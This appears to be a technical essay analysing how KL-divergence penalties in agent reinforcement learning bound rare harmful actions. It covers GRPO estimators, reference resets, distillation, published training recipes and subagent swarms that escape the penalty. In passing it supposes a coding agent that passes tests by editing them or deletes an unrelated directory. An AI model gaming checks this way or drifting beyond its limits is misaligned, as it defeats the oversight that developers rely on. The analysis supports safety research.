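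Averaging the divergence over tokens gives long tasks too little weight. A 200-token task with a total divergence of 0.2 nats averages 0.001 nats per token, and a 20,000-token task with a total of 40 nats averages 0.002. The second task's total is 200 times as large, but its average-based penalty is only twice as large. GRPO divides the reward term by the same length, which preserves the balance between reward and penalty within each task, but the bound on bad events applies only to the total divergence.

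If a developer subtracts the average from the reward, the agent can also reduce its penalty without changing its behaviour, by writing extra text that the reference would have written too. Doubling the length this way halves the average and leaves the total unchanged.

### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

The placement of the penalty also determines which tokens are penalized for a divergence. In policy-gradient training, each update moves the log-probability of every sampled token by an amount proportional to a weight. Tang and Munos derive the weight that correctly reduces trajectory KL, which is, for each token, the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the trajectory. Adding the log-ratios to the reward produces this weight on average, because reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it.

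A KL term in the loss works differently because the software differentiates the divergence at each token while treating the context as fixed. Even a correct version therefore weights each token only by its own log-ratio and omits the effect of earlier tokens on later contexts. For this reason, Tang and Munos describe the result as a partial gradient at best. Yao and colleagues prove the same point for a broader family of penalties and show that it still holds when the training data come from the current policy.

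In the coding example, the tests fail 30 per cent of the time, and the policy's choice after a failure diverges by 0.31 nats. A penalty in the reward counts this later divergence against the decision to run the tests, adding an expected 0.09 nats, while a penalty in the loss does not.

A penalty in the loss ignores how an action affects later divergence, which matters more when the later behaviour is further from the reference's. Suppose an agent asks for administrator access exactly as often as the reference does, but then uses that access in ways that diverge by 20 nats on average. A penalty in the loss pulls the later commands towards the reference but doesn't discourage the request. A penalty in the reward also counts the expected 20 nats of later divergence against the request, so the agent can learn to avoid requesting access.

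### What GRPO's estimate does to rare actions

GRPO's estimate also weakens the safety argument, which relies on the penalty growing as actions become rarer under the reference. Differentiating ρ − 1 − ln ρ gives the sampled token a weight of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. This weight is always below 1, so the update's resistance to a sampled action never exceeds β. If the policy takes an action half the time and the reference takes it once in a million times, the weight is almost exactly 1, while the plain log-ratio would give about 13. If the reference takes the action once in a billion times, the log-ratio rises to about 20, but GRPO's weight is still almost exactly 1.

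Tang and Munos show that this update minimises KL(reference ‖ policy), with the two models in the opposite order from the intended penalty. That divergence mainly penalises a policy for dropping things that the reference does. When training combines it with a reward, the best policy becomes

policy(x) = β · reference(x) / (λ − reward(x))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The effect on rare actions is drastic. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million action that earns one extra unit of reward, the intended penalty at β = 0.1 held the action to about 2 per cent. The formula for the reversed penalty gives 90 per cent, and it would give nearly the same figure for a one-in-a-billion action.

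A policy has to try an action before training can reinforce it, so a training run may never reach this optimum. The formula also covers only a single choice. Tang and Munos note that GRPO's update for a sequence of tokens isn't the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence, so no equally simple formula describes where training ends up.

A better estimator is half the squared log-ratio, which, used as a loss, gives the correct gradient at each token but still leaves out the later tokens. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) also recommends it and notes that many open-source projects were differentiating their KL estimates incorrectly when Tang and Munos wrote their paper.

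### Evidence from training runs

How much these differences matter depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001 and found that GRPO's estimate and the correct token-level gradient gave about the same reward for a given KL. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. GRPO's estimate barely reduced the sequence KL. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and estimators that counted later tokens reduced it faster.

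Counting later tokens also adds noise. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports a similar imitation experiment in which adding future divergence to each token's loss never beat the ordinary token-level version. It attributes this to noise from hundreds of later tokens, which swamps the signal about the current one. Agent trajectories are longer, so the problem should be worse for them.

On mathematics problems without tools, Shah and colleagues found that putting the plain log-ratio in the reward worked better than putting GRPO's divergence estimate in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training domain. When they moved GRPO's estimate into the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried.

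Putting the KL penalty in the reward also works badly with GRPO's normalisation. Yao and colleagues subtracted the KL from the reward before GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation, and training collapsed on all three models they tried. One problem is that when every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, and the normalisation scales those differences up to full size however small β is. Shah and colleagues avoided this because their method subtracts the average reward of the other answers without dividing by the standard deviation.

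Yao and colleagues compute GRPO's advantage from the original rewards and then, at each token, subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the usual loss penalty on all six mathematics benchmarks and left the policy closer to the reference. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse than the loss penalty on four of the six.

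For agents, the available evidence favours placing the penalty in the loss, at least for task performance. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, with the search results masked. With WARP, which penalises each token for all later divergence, the model answered 10.6 per cent of questions correctly. With GRPO and a token-level penalty, it answered 31.2 per cent correctly, rising to 34.8 per cent when the reference was a slowly updated average of the policy's own past weights. Zhang and Ba conclude that long agent tasks need token-level KL, though they accept that the sequence-level version matches the stated objective. WARP is a complete training method, so the gap may not come from the KL term alone. The comparison also measures only correct answers, and an agent can answer more questions correctly while drifting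 further from its reference.

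## Are current agents still held to a fixed reference?

Many current agents are not held to a fixed reference. Some training recipes from 2025 and 2026 still penalise divergence from a fixed reference model, but others replace the reference during training, compare the policy only with its own previous version, train it to match a teacher model, or make no comparison. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, note that the developers of leading open models show little consensus even on which objective to optimise. Readers need to check a particular agent's recipe to know whether it was held to a fixed reference, and the answer can differ between stages of the same training run.

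### Recipes that keep a reference

*SciLENS* (2026), a recipe for agents that search scientific papers for evidence, subtracts γ · KL(policy ‖ reference) from the objective, where γ has the role of β. The stated purpose is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. Any protection against rare disasters is then a by-product, and developers who keep the penalty to prevent forgetting will probably set its strength from benchmark scores.

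DeepSeek has used a reference penalty in several generations of models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) both include GRPO's KL estimate in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single reinforcement-learning stage. The training objective keeps the penalty but corrects the KL estimate.

The correction multiplies the usual estimate by w, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch:

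w · (ρ − 1 − ln ρ)

Here ρ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Because w also depends on the current policy, the optimiser differentiates through it, and the terms linear in ρ cancel. The weight on the sampled token changes from 1 − ρ to −w · ln ρ, which is the plain log-ratio times w.

This correction fixes the weakness with rare actions because the weight keeps growing as an action becomes rarer under the reference. Like other penalties in the loss, the corrected penalty still doesn't account for later divergence.

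DeepSeek said it corrected the estimate to make training more stable. When the policy gives a token a thousandth of the reference's probability, the old estimate pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 999, and the corrected one does so with a weight of 6.9 times w. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the very large weights produced noisy updates that gradually degraded the model's samples.

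The developers also found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could improve performance. One model can therefore be trained with a penalty on some tasks and without one on others, even though all the tasks update the same weights.

### Recipes that reset the reference

A developer can also keep the penalty but replace the reference with the current policy from time to time. Huang and colleagues cite ProRL (a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning) and DeepSeek's earlier reasoning work as examples.

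The formula from Korbak and colleagues shows how resets affect the safety argument. Suppose training reaches the best policy before each reset. That policy becomes the next reference, and the next period multiplies its probabilities by the same reward factor again. After k periods,

policy(x) = original reference(x) · exp(k · reward(x)/β) / Z

This is also the best policy for a single fixed reference with a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million action that earned one extra unit of reward reached a probability of about 2 per cent at β = 0.1. One reset and a second period raise that probability to 99.8 per cent. The training log would then show a divergence of 3.8 nats from the current reference, although the policy is 13.8 nats from the original one.

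Huang and colleagues recommend resets because resets let a policy move far from the starting model. They construct a case with one prompt in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A penalty for diverging from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal final policy also permits the collapse along the way. With resets, the developer can penalise divergence strongly within each period and still reach the optimum over many periods.

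The result describes the worst case for one-shot answers, so it doesn't show that a fixed reference would stall any particular agent. But it explains why an engineer might see one as an obstacle.

### Recipes without a reference

*GLM-5* (2026) describes an open model built for coding and other agent tasks. The model's reasoning stage uses IcePop, the stabilising method also used in *SciLENS*, but the developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement".

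Two other restraints remain. One is PPO-style clipping, with limits of 20 per cent downwards and 28 per cent upwards. The other is IcePop's filter, which compares the probabilities that the training software and the text-generating software assign to the same token under the same weights. If one probability is more than twice the other, the filter drops the token from the update. The GLM-5 formula calls this threshold β and sets it to 2, but this β is not a KL penalty coefficient.

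For agent tasks, GLM-5's training compares each token's current probability with the one recorded when the model generated it. The developers chose this partly to avoid keeping track of older versions of the model.

*DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for training models that reason between tool calls, includes the term β · KL(policy ‖ reference) in its GRPO loss and gives a formula for estimating the KL divergence. Its listed settings give β as 0.0, which removes the term from the loss.

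DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two influential GRPO variants from 2025, drop the penalty as well. The DAPO paper argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. The Dr. GRPO paper argues that the penalty was meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and reasoning tasks usually use a rule-based checker instead. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

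### Kimi K2.5 and the previous policy

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an open-weight agent model from the company Moonshot AI. Its objective has a divergence penalty, but the comparison is with the previous policy, which also generated the batch. For each problem, that policy writes K answers, and training then maximises

(1/N) · Σ [ clip(r, low, high) · (reward − average reward) − τ · (ln r)² ]

The sum is over all N tokens the policy generated in the batch. For each token, r is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the previous one. The average reward is taken over the K answers to the same problem. The developer sets the two clipping limits and the penalty strength τ.

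Unlike PPO, Kimi's rule removes the reward's influence on any token whose r is outside the clipping range, whichever way the reward was pushing. Suppose the upper limit is 1.2 and a token has reached r = 1.3, but its answer turned out worse than average. PPO would let the update lower the token's probability, since this moves r back towards the range. Under Kimi's rule, only the squared term still acts on the token, pulling r back towards 1.

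The squared term is twice the half-squared log-ratio that Tang and Munos recommend, so near r = 1 it acts like a token-level KL penalty with a coefficient of 2τ. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) prefers the squared form for long texts because GRPO's usual estimate contains an exponential that can become unstable over a whole sequence. However, the squared term is a poor measure of the divergence. Yao and colleagues show that the average of the half-squared form is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the squared KL, so a logged value of the squared term isn't the divergence in nats.

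At the start of each round, the current and previous policies are identical. Every r is 1 (apart from small mismatches between the training and generating software), so the squared term is zero and has no effect on the update. It penalizes the policy only for moving within the round, and the next round measures movement from wherever the policy ended up. No term in the objective refers to the base model or to the supervised model that reinforcement learning started from.

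The developers say the clipping is meant to limit the mismatch between the policy that generated the text and the policy being trained. They found it essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The same algorithm trains the orchestrator in Kimi's system of parallel subagents.

### How small updates add up

Clipping and other trust-region methods limit how much the policy changes in each round, keeping each update within a region where the batch is still informative. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) expresses PPO's clipping as a mask on token updates. The mask only blocks further movement and never pulls the policy back, so a policy that has moved can stay where it is.

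A token's ratio is also a crude measure of change, because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A newer method, DPPO, measures the divergence between the two policies' full next-token distributions, or closely approximates it from the most probable tokens. Zhou and colleagues refine this method by predicting whether an update will increase that divergence. Both methods measure each step better, but still relative to the policy that generated the current batch.

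If an action's probability rises by 20 per cent per round, the most that a typical clipping range rewards, the action becomes a million times as probable after 76 rounds. With GLM-5's upper limit of 28 per cent, this takes 56 rounds. A limit on KL per round would barely restrict the early part of this growth, since raising the probability of a one-in-a-million action by 20 per cent adds only about 0.00000002 nats of KL. Training can reinforce the action only if the policy tries it, which may never happen for something so rare. But if it does happen, the clipping rule does not stop the growth, and DeepSeek-V3.2 trained for thousands of steps.

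A simple model shows how total divergence depends on the direction of the updates. The policy is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and each update moves only its mean. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, so an update of 0.001 nats moves the mean by √0.002, or about 0.045. The table shows the result of 1,000 such updates in a space with many dimensions.

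| Direction of the updates | Typical distance moved | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and random | 1.4 | about 1 nat |
| A tenth of each step in a shared direction, the rest random | 4.7 | about 11 nats |
| All the same | 44.7 | 1,000 nats |

Random steps mostly cancel, so the divergence grows in proportion to their number. When steps point in the same direction, their lengths add, so the divergence grows with the square of their number. Even a small shared component eventually dominates. After 10,000 updates, the divergence reaches about 1,000 nats when the steps share a small component, compared with 10 nats when they are purely random.

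Language models aren't Gaussians, so these figures illustrate the range of possibilities and don't predict the drift of a real run. Reinforcement learning updates do have something in common, because the same reward shapes all of them. A logged value of 0.001 nats per update is compatible with every row of the table, and we can only tell which row applies by comparing the current model with the original.

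### When the reference is a teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to give each token the probability that a teacher model would give it. The loss is KL(policy ‖ teacher), where the policy is the student. An anchoring penalty has the same form, with a reference model instead of the teacher, but the teacher is usually a model that reinforcement learning has already changed.

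GLM-5's training ends with a step that uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, because training on one objective after another had eroded earlier skills. The prompts come from the teachers' own training sets, and ln(teacher/policy) for each token replaces the reward-based advantage. The teachers include checkpoints from both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so this step may restore some of the behaviour that the missing KL term would have protected. However, it acts on selected prompts, after the policy has drifted.

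*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives distillation a larger role. The developers first train a specialist for each domain, using GRPO with settings close to those of their earlier models. Distillation then replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of V3.2 completely. More than ten teachers contribute to one student, which minimises

Σ wᵢ · KL(policy ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of teacher i. The software compares the full next-token distributions, because estimates from sampled tokens alone were noisy and often made training unstable.

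*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report on the successor to K2.5, describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. Study notes on the report by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, count nine resulting experts, which then teach a single student. A newsletter summary with the same title adds that the teacher for the relevant domain and effort level provides the student's reward, which is capped in size. The summary does not give the objective used to train the experts.

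Suppose a base model takes a bad action one time in a million, and reinforcement learning has produced a teacher that takes it half the time. A student that copies the teacher exactly has a distillation loss of zero, although it is 6.2 nats from the base model. A student that still behaves like the base model has a loss of 0.69 nats, so the divergence term pushes it towards the bad action.

An identity makes the connection with anchoring exact:

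KL(policy ‖ teacher) = KL(policy ‖ base) − expected ln(teacher/base)

Minimising the left side is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty towards the base model at β = 1, where the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the teacher to its probability under the base. This reward encourages the student to depart from the base in the same ways as the teacher. If the reward is given a weight above 1, the optimal student moves further from the base than the teacher did, in the same direction. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) aims for students that surpass their teachers, and notes that using the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning requires access to that version and more computation.

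Using several teachers could in principle limit the effect of any one teacher's errors. If two teachers have equal weight on a prompt, the best student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of theirs. An action with a probability of one half under one teacher and one in a million under the other would have a probability of about one in a thousand under the student. This protection disappears if the relevant specialist has most of the weight on each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the student as learning from the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on code, so the other teachers would do little to correct the coding expert's errors on coding tasks.

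Distillation can still anchor the trained model if the teacher is a fixed model that the developer has tested and trusts. Readers can't tell this from the formula, so they have to find out how the teacher was made.

The large open recipes combine these choices:

| Model | Comparison during reinforcement learning | Later distillation |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Reference model, with a strength that varies by domain | None after the mixed stage |
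| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO with settings close to earlier models | More than ten specialist teachers |
| *GLM-5* | No reference, only clipping and filtering | Checkpoints from earlier stages |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Previous policy | None described |
| *Kimi K3* | No objective in the published summaries | Experts for each domain and effort level |

### What closed laboratories do not disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest current models, and as far as their public documents show, none of them has published a comparable objective for its current agents. Outsiders don't know whether these agents were trained with a divergence penalty. If they were, outsiders also don't know, among other details, the reference model, any schedule for resetting it, the coefficient, which tokens the penalty covered or the total divergence at the end of training.

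OpenAI used to disclose more about this. Its 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, described a KL penalty at each token, which *DeepSeek-R1* cites as the standard way to combine the penalty with PPO. But the InstructGPT work is weak evidence about agents trained four years later. The open recipes don't settle the question either, because they disagree with each other.

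### The case for and against a fixed reference

Engineers who drop the reference expect faster improvement and lower costs. They can also point out that a penalty with β = 0.001 already guaranteed almost nothing about rare events.

The argument from rule-based checkers is less convincing for agents than for mathematics, because a checker covers only part of what an agent does. A coding agent can pass the tests by editing them, or earn full reward for a correct program despite deleting an unrelated directory while writing it. Without a reference, nothing in the objective discourages such side effects. This supports using a fixed reference with a meaningful coefficient, which few of the recipes above do.

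Evidence also suggests that models trained with reinforcement learning stay fairly close to their starting point without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For each task, they compared supervised training on worked examples with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term. They ran dozens of configurations and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as GRPO improved the new skill. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of the model's earlier ability.

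The researchers think reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training because it trains on the model's own samples. It can reinforce only what the model already does with some regularity, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the original model. Supervised examples need not resemble the model's own outputs. In a small image-classification experiment, the researchers identified the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that closeness to the original model mattered more than the training method.

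Even the closest policy that reliably solves a task can be some distance from the starting model. If the starting model succeeds with probability s, the closest policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of −ln s from it. That is 0.7 nats for a task the starting model solves half the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1 per cent of the time. Developers of agents deliberately choose hard training tasks. GLM-5's training data, for example, favoured mathematics and science problems that its predecessor rarely or never solved.

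Shenfeld and colleagues also measured KL(reference ‖ policy), the reverse of the usual penalty. If a policy takes an action half the time that the reference takes one time in a million, this measure is 0.69 nats, while the usual one is 6.2. It is still 0.69 if the reference takes the action one time in a billion. A low value is therefore good evidence that the model has kept its old behaviour, but weak evidence that it hasn't added a rare and dangerous one.

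The link between divergence and forgetting is uncertain. In the image experiment, a curve based on KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, which is the figure the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes. For the language models, it explained 71 per cent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirmed that GRPO moved less and forgot less than supervised training, but found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less than those with a smaller one.

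These findings involve a different kind of reward from the collapse that Huang and colleagues describe, which may explain why the two appear to conflict. With a pass-or-fail reward on a single prompt, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so the two rise and fall together. The collapse requires partial credit, which lets a mediocre answer become more likely while the best one becomes less likely. Agent training recipes often add partial rewards, such as for brevity or finished subtasks, so results from short runs with pass-or-fail rewards may not apply to them. A developer who trains an agent without a reference won't know how far it has moved from the original model without measuring the distance.

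## What happens to the penalty when a model delegates to subagents?

When a model delegates to subagents, a penalty on its own tokens leaves out most of the text that the system writes. In the most common training setup, the subagents' reports reach the orchestrator as environment tokens, so the penalty doesn't cover them or anything else the subagents wrote. This leaves no gap if the subagents run on a fixed model, because they cancel out of the divergence, as a search engine does. But if they run on the weights being trained, the omitted divergence can be a thousand times larger than the divergence the penalty counts.

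Developers often call such a system a swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a swarm as a system in which a single orchestrator creates subagents during the task and can run them in parallel. The subagents can have different models, tools and contexts, so one swarm can contain both kinds of subagent.

### How Kimi trains its orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* describes a method for training an orchestrator called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). A training task runs like this:

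1. The orchestrator reads the task and either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents, each with its own subtask.
2. The subagents work in parallel. They run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at earlier points in its training.
3. Their results go into the orchestrator's context as observations, like the output of any other tool.
4. The orchestrator continues until it gives a final answer, and the optimiser then updates only the orchestrator.

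The developers give two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is that the final result is a poor guide to which agent deserves credit. A run can reach a correct answer even though several subagents made mistakes, and one bad subagent can spoil the work of twenty good ones. Training every subagent on the shared result would therefore reinforce some mistakes and discourage some good work. The second reason is that training everything together is unstable. An orchestrator can more easily learn what its subagents are good at if they aren't changing at the same time. PARL does start with small subagents and switch to larger ones later, which saves computation.

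The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because an orchestrator in training can learn to do all the work itself, a failure the developers call serial collapse. On its own, this bonus would encourage the orchestrator to start subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term scores the solution to the whole task. The developers lower λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which leaves only this score.

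The bonus for starting subagents directly rewards the model for delegating more than it used to. If the original model seldom delegated, a penalty for diverging from it would discourage that change. PARL has no such penalty because it uses K2.5's general objective, which compares the policy only with its previous version. Once the bonuses have faded, no term in the objective pushes the orchestrator back towards its original rate of delegation.

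PARL also limits the length of a task, measured in critical steps. For each stage, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start 100 subagents and each works for 50 steps, the stage has 51 critical steps, although the system has taken 5,001. Critical steps are a sensible measure of waiting time, but the limit doesn't tighten as the orchestrator adds subagents, and neither does a penalty that covers only the orchestrator's tokens.

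*Kimi K2.5* reports that a swarm could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps when Moonshot AI released the model in January 2026. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for Kimi K2.6, released that April. The swarm product now runs on Kimi K3. Subagents take most of these steps. In tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the developers allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each subagent 100. If a 1,500-step swarm kept to 15 orchestrator steps, the subagents would take the other 99 per cent.

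### Which agents does training update?

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes freezing the subagents as the most common approach and the one that uses the fewest resources. It also describes two alternatives. One is joint training with a shared baseline, in which the orchestrator and subagents learn together. This method compares each agent's result with the same team-wide baseline but calculates a separate advantage for each agent. Plain GRPO is unstable in this setting, and the Dr. MAS method stabilises it by normalising the advantages separately for each agent.

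The other alternative gives each agent or role its own training signal. The M-GRPO method does this for a main agent and its subagents. MATPO does it with a single set of weights, which acts as the planner in some contexts and the worker in others.

These categories don't show whether any of the agents is anchored. Zhang compares the methods by their rewards and how they assign credit, and gives no KL terms for M-GRPO, MATPO or Dr. MAS. In principle, a developer who trains several agents can give each one its own reference and coefficient:

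total penalty = β₀ · KL(orchestrator) + β₁ · KL(subagent 1) + β₂ · KL(subagent 2) + …

An agent whose penalty coefficient is zero can drift from its reference, however strongly the developer penalizes the other agents. Similarly, when one set of weights both plans and runs commands, a penalty on the planner's tokens keeps the model near the reference when it writes plans, but doesn't guarantee that it stays near the reference when it runs commands.

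Separate penalties also do not count a subagent's divergence against the decision to start it. Suppose a subagent runs on the trained weights and diverges by 40 nats. Tang and Munos's derivation, applied to the whole system, would count those 40 nats against the orchestrator's decision to start the subagent. With separate penalties, training pulls the subagent's tokens towards the reference but does not push the orchestrator to start fewer subagents.

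However, if the penalty counted every subagent's divergence, 100 such subagents would reduce the orchestrator's reward by 4 units at β = 0.001, whereas a correct answer typically earns 1. The orchestrator would do better to answer alone, even if it were usually wrong. A developer who wants a working swarm therefore has a good reason not to penalise the full system-level divergence, at least until the subagents are much closer to the reference.

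Outsiders know even less about the leading closed systems. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run several agents at once, but Zhang could not tell from the public material whether the companies train this coordination with reinforcement learning.

### Training with frozen subagents

Two research systems show how much the training can vary even when the subagents stay fixed. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the orchestrator. It proposes an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks and assigns each to one of two subagents, which the paper calls executors. To judge a decision, the software goes back to that point in the task, samples alternatives and runs each to the end. Because the alternatives share the same history, differences in outcome are easier to attribute to the decision.

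The loss included a KL term with a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the value in Search-R1. During training, both executors ran on the same Qwen model that the orchestrator had started from. If that model was also the reference, as is usual in GRPO, only the orchestrator could diverge from it. The KL term then covered all the divergence between the trained system and one run entirely on the reference model, provided it counted everything the orchestrator wrote. Liu and colleagues describe the trained actions as the text of the goals and plans. The orchestrator's system also writes summaries of the executors' results, and if the trained weights produced these summaries but the penalty excluded them, the KL term missed their divergence.

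In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 records of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, directing subagents. Their stated objective raises the probability of the recorded decisions and has no KL term, so the trained orchestrator may be close to its starting model or far from it.

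A third approach addresses the problem of unclear credit. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a subagent that runs into trouble can pause and ask the orchestrator for a clearer goal, another tool or more time. Afterwards, a copy of the orchestrator's model judges whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. If it did, the copy writes advice on what to do differently. The same model with this advice in its context becomes the teacher, and training moves the orchestrator towards what the teacher would have written. As in other distillation, the orchestrator has to change to match the teacher, so this isn't anchoring.

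### What do the subagents add to the divergence?

A swarm's system-level divergence is the KL divergence between everything the swarm does and everything a comparison system would do, so a developer has to specify the comparison system before measuring the divergence. One obvious choice is a system that uses the reference model in every role that the trained system fills with a language model.

Tool outputs cancel as they did for a single agent, which leaves

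KL(system) = expected log-ratios on orchestrator tokens + expected log-ratios on subagent tokens

Running subagents in parallel doesn't change the sum, because each subagent's probabilities depend only on its own context. A subagent's tokens also cancel if the comparison system uses the same model for that subagent.

Suppose an orchestrator writes 2,000 tokens and diverges from its reference by an average of 0.002 nats per token. The penalty counts 4 nats. The orchestrator starts 100 subagents, and each writes 20,000 tokens, for a total of 2 million. The divergence left out depends on what runs the subagents:

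| Subagents in the trained system | Subagents in the comparison system | Nats counted | Nats left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Reference model | 4 | 0 |
| Copies of the trained policy, at 0.002 nats per token | Reference model | 4 | 4,000 |
| Earlier checkpoint, at 0.001 nats per token | Reference model | 4 | 2,000 |
| Outside model | Same outside model | 4 | 0 |
| Outside model, at 0.3 nats per token | Reference model | 4 | 600,000 |

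The per-token figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

If the subagents run on the reference, the 4 nats are the whole divergence, even though the orchestrator wrote only one token in a thousand. The single-agent limit on bad events still applies. With 4 nats, an event that the reference system causes once in a million tasks can occur in at most about 34 per cent of tasks.

If the subagents are copies of the trained policy, the logged divergence is still 4 nats, but the system has diverged by 4,004. The loss mask excludes the subagents' tokens as if they came from a fixed environment, even though the model in training generates them. A developer could correct this by adding the subagents' log-ratios to the total, but the average would stay at 0.002 nats per token whether it covered one agent or all 101. To keep the whole system within 3 nats, the average would have to fall to about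 0.0000015 nats per token.

The figure of 0.002 for the copies is a guess when training covers only the orchestrator. Training on planning and delegation may have shifted the model's probabilities less, or more, in contexts where a subagent edits files. The orchestrator's log contains no tokens from those contexts, so the developer would have to run the subagents and compare their probabilities with the reference model's.

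Multi-agent systems commonly use several copies of one model. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a framework that organises agents without training them. In its programming tests, each team consisted of several instances of one coding agent, all running the same model. If a developer builds such a team from a model trained by reinforcement learning, every member adds to the total divergence.

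Kimi's frozen subagents are earlier checkpoints. They add no new divergence per token while the orchestrator trains, but freezing them doesn't undo any divergence from earlier training, so they may still be far from a trusted reference. The released product may also use different subagents from those used in training. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 powers the current swarm but doesn't specify which checkpoint runs the subagents.

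Ruan and colleagues' small orchestrator, a Qwen model, delegated to subagents running on an outside model, Gemini 3 Flash. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical research questions, Gemini alone in a simple tool loop answered 49 per cent correctly. The score rose to 57 per cent when the untrained Qwen model directed Gemini, and to 68 per cent after Qwen was fine-tuned. The two Qwen systems are a natural comparison for anchoring because they differ only in the orchestrator, so Gemini's tokens cancel in the divergence between them.

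This comparison measures how much the system has changed because of the orchestrator's training. Like any comparison with a reference, it doesn't show whether the system was acceptable before that training.

If the baseline replaces the outside model with the orchestrator's reference, the divergence can be far more than 0.002 nats per token, because the two models are unrelated. It is infinite if one writes something to which the other gives zero probability. Developers often can't compute it, because the provider may not release token probabilities and the two models may divide text into different tokens. Most of the divergence would also reflect harmless differences in style. Testing the outside model's behaviour directly is more informative than measuring its distance from the reference.

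An orchestrator can shift calls between models with very little divergence. Liu and colleagues labelled one executor as weaker and cheaper and the other as stronger and more expensive. On simulated household tasks, the share of calls to the weaker one fell from 55 to 32 per cent during training. If each call were an independent choice at those rates, the shift would add only 0.11 nats per call. Both executors ran on the same model during training, with different context limits. In a system with a small model and a much more capable one, the same 0.11 nats could move nearly a quarter of the calls from one model to the other.

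### How does the number of subagents affect the risk?

Starting more subagents makes it more likely that something goes wrong, even if every subagent runs on the reference. Suppose a reference subagent does something disastrous in one subtask out of a million. If a task uses 100 subagents, each doing one subtask, then about one run in 10,000 will include a disaster.

Suppose the reference orchestrator starts 100 subagents in one task out of 100 and a single subagent otherwise, while the trained orchestrator always starts 100. The trained orchestrator diverges from the reference by 4.6 nats. Its system has a disaster in one task in 10,000, about 50 times as often as the reference system. The subagents have not changed, and the penalty on the orchestrator correctly counts the full divergence. A bonus for starting subagents encourages this kind of change.

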